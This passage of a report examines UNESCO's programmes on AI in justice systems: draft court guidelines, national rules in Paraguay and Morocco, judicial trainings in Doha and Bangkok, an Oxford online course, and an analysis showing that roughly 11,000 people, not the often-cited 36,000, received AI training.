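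Another weakness of the draft is its reason for keeping human judges. Gutiérrez argues that chatbots cannot replace legal reasoning because they combine words by probability, without understanding a legal problem. Marval's summary suggests that the final text kept this argument, which is less persuasive now than in 2024 because AI systems have become much better at long and difficult reasoning. Accountability is a better argument. Saad points out in *UNESCO Just Drew the Red Lines for AI in Courts* that nobody can cross-examine an algorithm or hold it responsible, and this would be true even of a system that never made a mistake.

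#### Rules that courts have adopted

The guidelines are not binding, so their effect depends on how courts use them. The clearest example is Paraguay, whose Supreme Court adopted rules that UNESCO had helped develop. The rules allow AI only as a support tool and require disclosure when it influences proceedings, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*.

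Morocco's Supreme Council of the Judiciary has also told judges that AI may help with research and preparation but never replace them (Whitehead, 2026, *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules*). The judiciary in England and Wales has taken a similar position. This resemblance alone doesn't show that UNESCO influenced them, because several countries had issued their own guidance before UNESCO published its draft.

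### Regional trainings and a second online course

The Toolkit was the textbook for a four-day training in Doha in December 2024. UNESCO organised the training with Qatar's justice ministry and National Commission for 34 judges and prosecutors from ten Arab countries. Practice Source's *Judicial Professionals from the Arab Region Trained on Artificial Intelligence* describes the event but does not mention Sibal. In 2025, UNESCO and UNDP, the UN's development agency, ran a three-day training in Bangkok. Twenty-seven judges from 13 countries attended, according to UNDP's *Strengthening Judicial Capacity on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is unclear whether Sibal had a role in it.

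Two or three people from each country attend such events, so the events can change a court system only if those participants teach their colleagues. Sibal's 2021 plan included training teachers for this purpose, but neither UNDP nor Practice Source reports how many participants have taught others.

In spring 2026 UNESCO and the University of Oxford opened a second free online course, "Artificial Intelligence, Justice and the Rule of Law". Participants study at their own pace and can earn an Oxford certificate, according to *UNESCO and University of Oxford launch a free global course on AI*, a notice from the Shanghai university SUFE. The European Union supported the course, which began in English, with French and Spanish versions due that June. YÖK (2026), Turkey's council of higher education, advertised it to supreme courts, judicial academies and law faculties. Sibal's role in the course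 is not documented.

He was still working at UNESCO and speaking publicly about the subject in June 2026. That month he was a guest on *Can AI be beneficial to justice systems in countries in conflict?* (2026), a podcast episode from DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance. In its summary, DCAF lists weak governance, bias and threats to judicial independence among the risks, and recommends human oversight and training.

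### Work for civil servants

Much less is public about training for ministries. In 2022 UNESCO published a competency framework for civil servants, a list of what officials should know and be able to do. It came from a working group of the Broadband Commission, a body that UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency set up to promote internet access. The framework covers planning and designing digital services, using and governing data, and managing digital projects. Because it was a group's work, it is weak evidence of Sibal's own views.

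Training officials could also reduce the load on courts. Miailhe argued in 2021 that clear standards for buying AI and checking that it follows the rules would make disputes easier to resolve. For instance, if a ministry finds out how a system works before signing the contract, a judge may not have to investigate it later. Jelassi said in Geneva that UNESCO had also developed training for members of parliament, police and security forces, though he was describing its work on protecting journalists, not on AI.

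### How many people UNESCO has trained

UNESCO often cites a figure of about 35,000 or 36,000 judicial operators in 160 countries, but this is not the number trained in AI.

| Source | Date | Number of people | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibal, in Internet Governance Forum | 2021 | about 23,000 | Freedom of expression, access to information, safety of journalists |
| Stankovich and colleagues | 2023 | over 34,800 | The same subjects, since 2014 |
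| Jelassi, in Digital Watch | 2024 | 36,000 | Freedom of expression and safety of journalists |
| Jelassi, in Digital Watch | 2024 | close to 6,000 | First run of the AI course |
| Media Rights Agenda | Undated | more than 11,000 | AI, since 2022 |

The best figure for AI training is therefore 11,000, less than a third of the number usually cited. About half of those people took the first online course, and Jelassi did not say how many finished it. Later accounts are also less precise about the larger figure, describing everyone in it as trained, where the Toolkit's foreword uses the word "involved". Saad writes that the guidelines were based on consultations with more than 36,000 judicial actors, probably misreading the training figure.

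These numbers don't measure what anyone learned. The Toolkit advises trainers to go further and look for changes in how participants and their institutions respect human rights. As a simpler start, UNESCO could give judges a short case file containing an invented judgment and a biased risk score, before the course and again six months after it, and count how many notice these problems each time.
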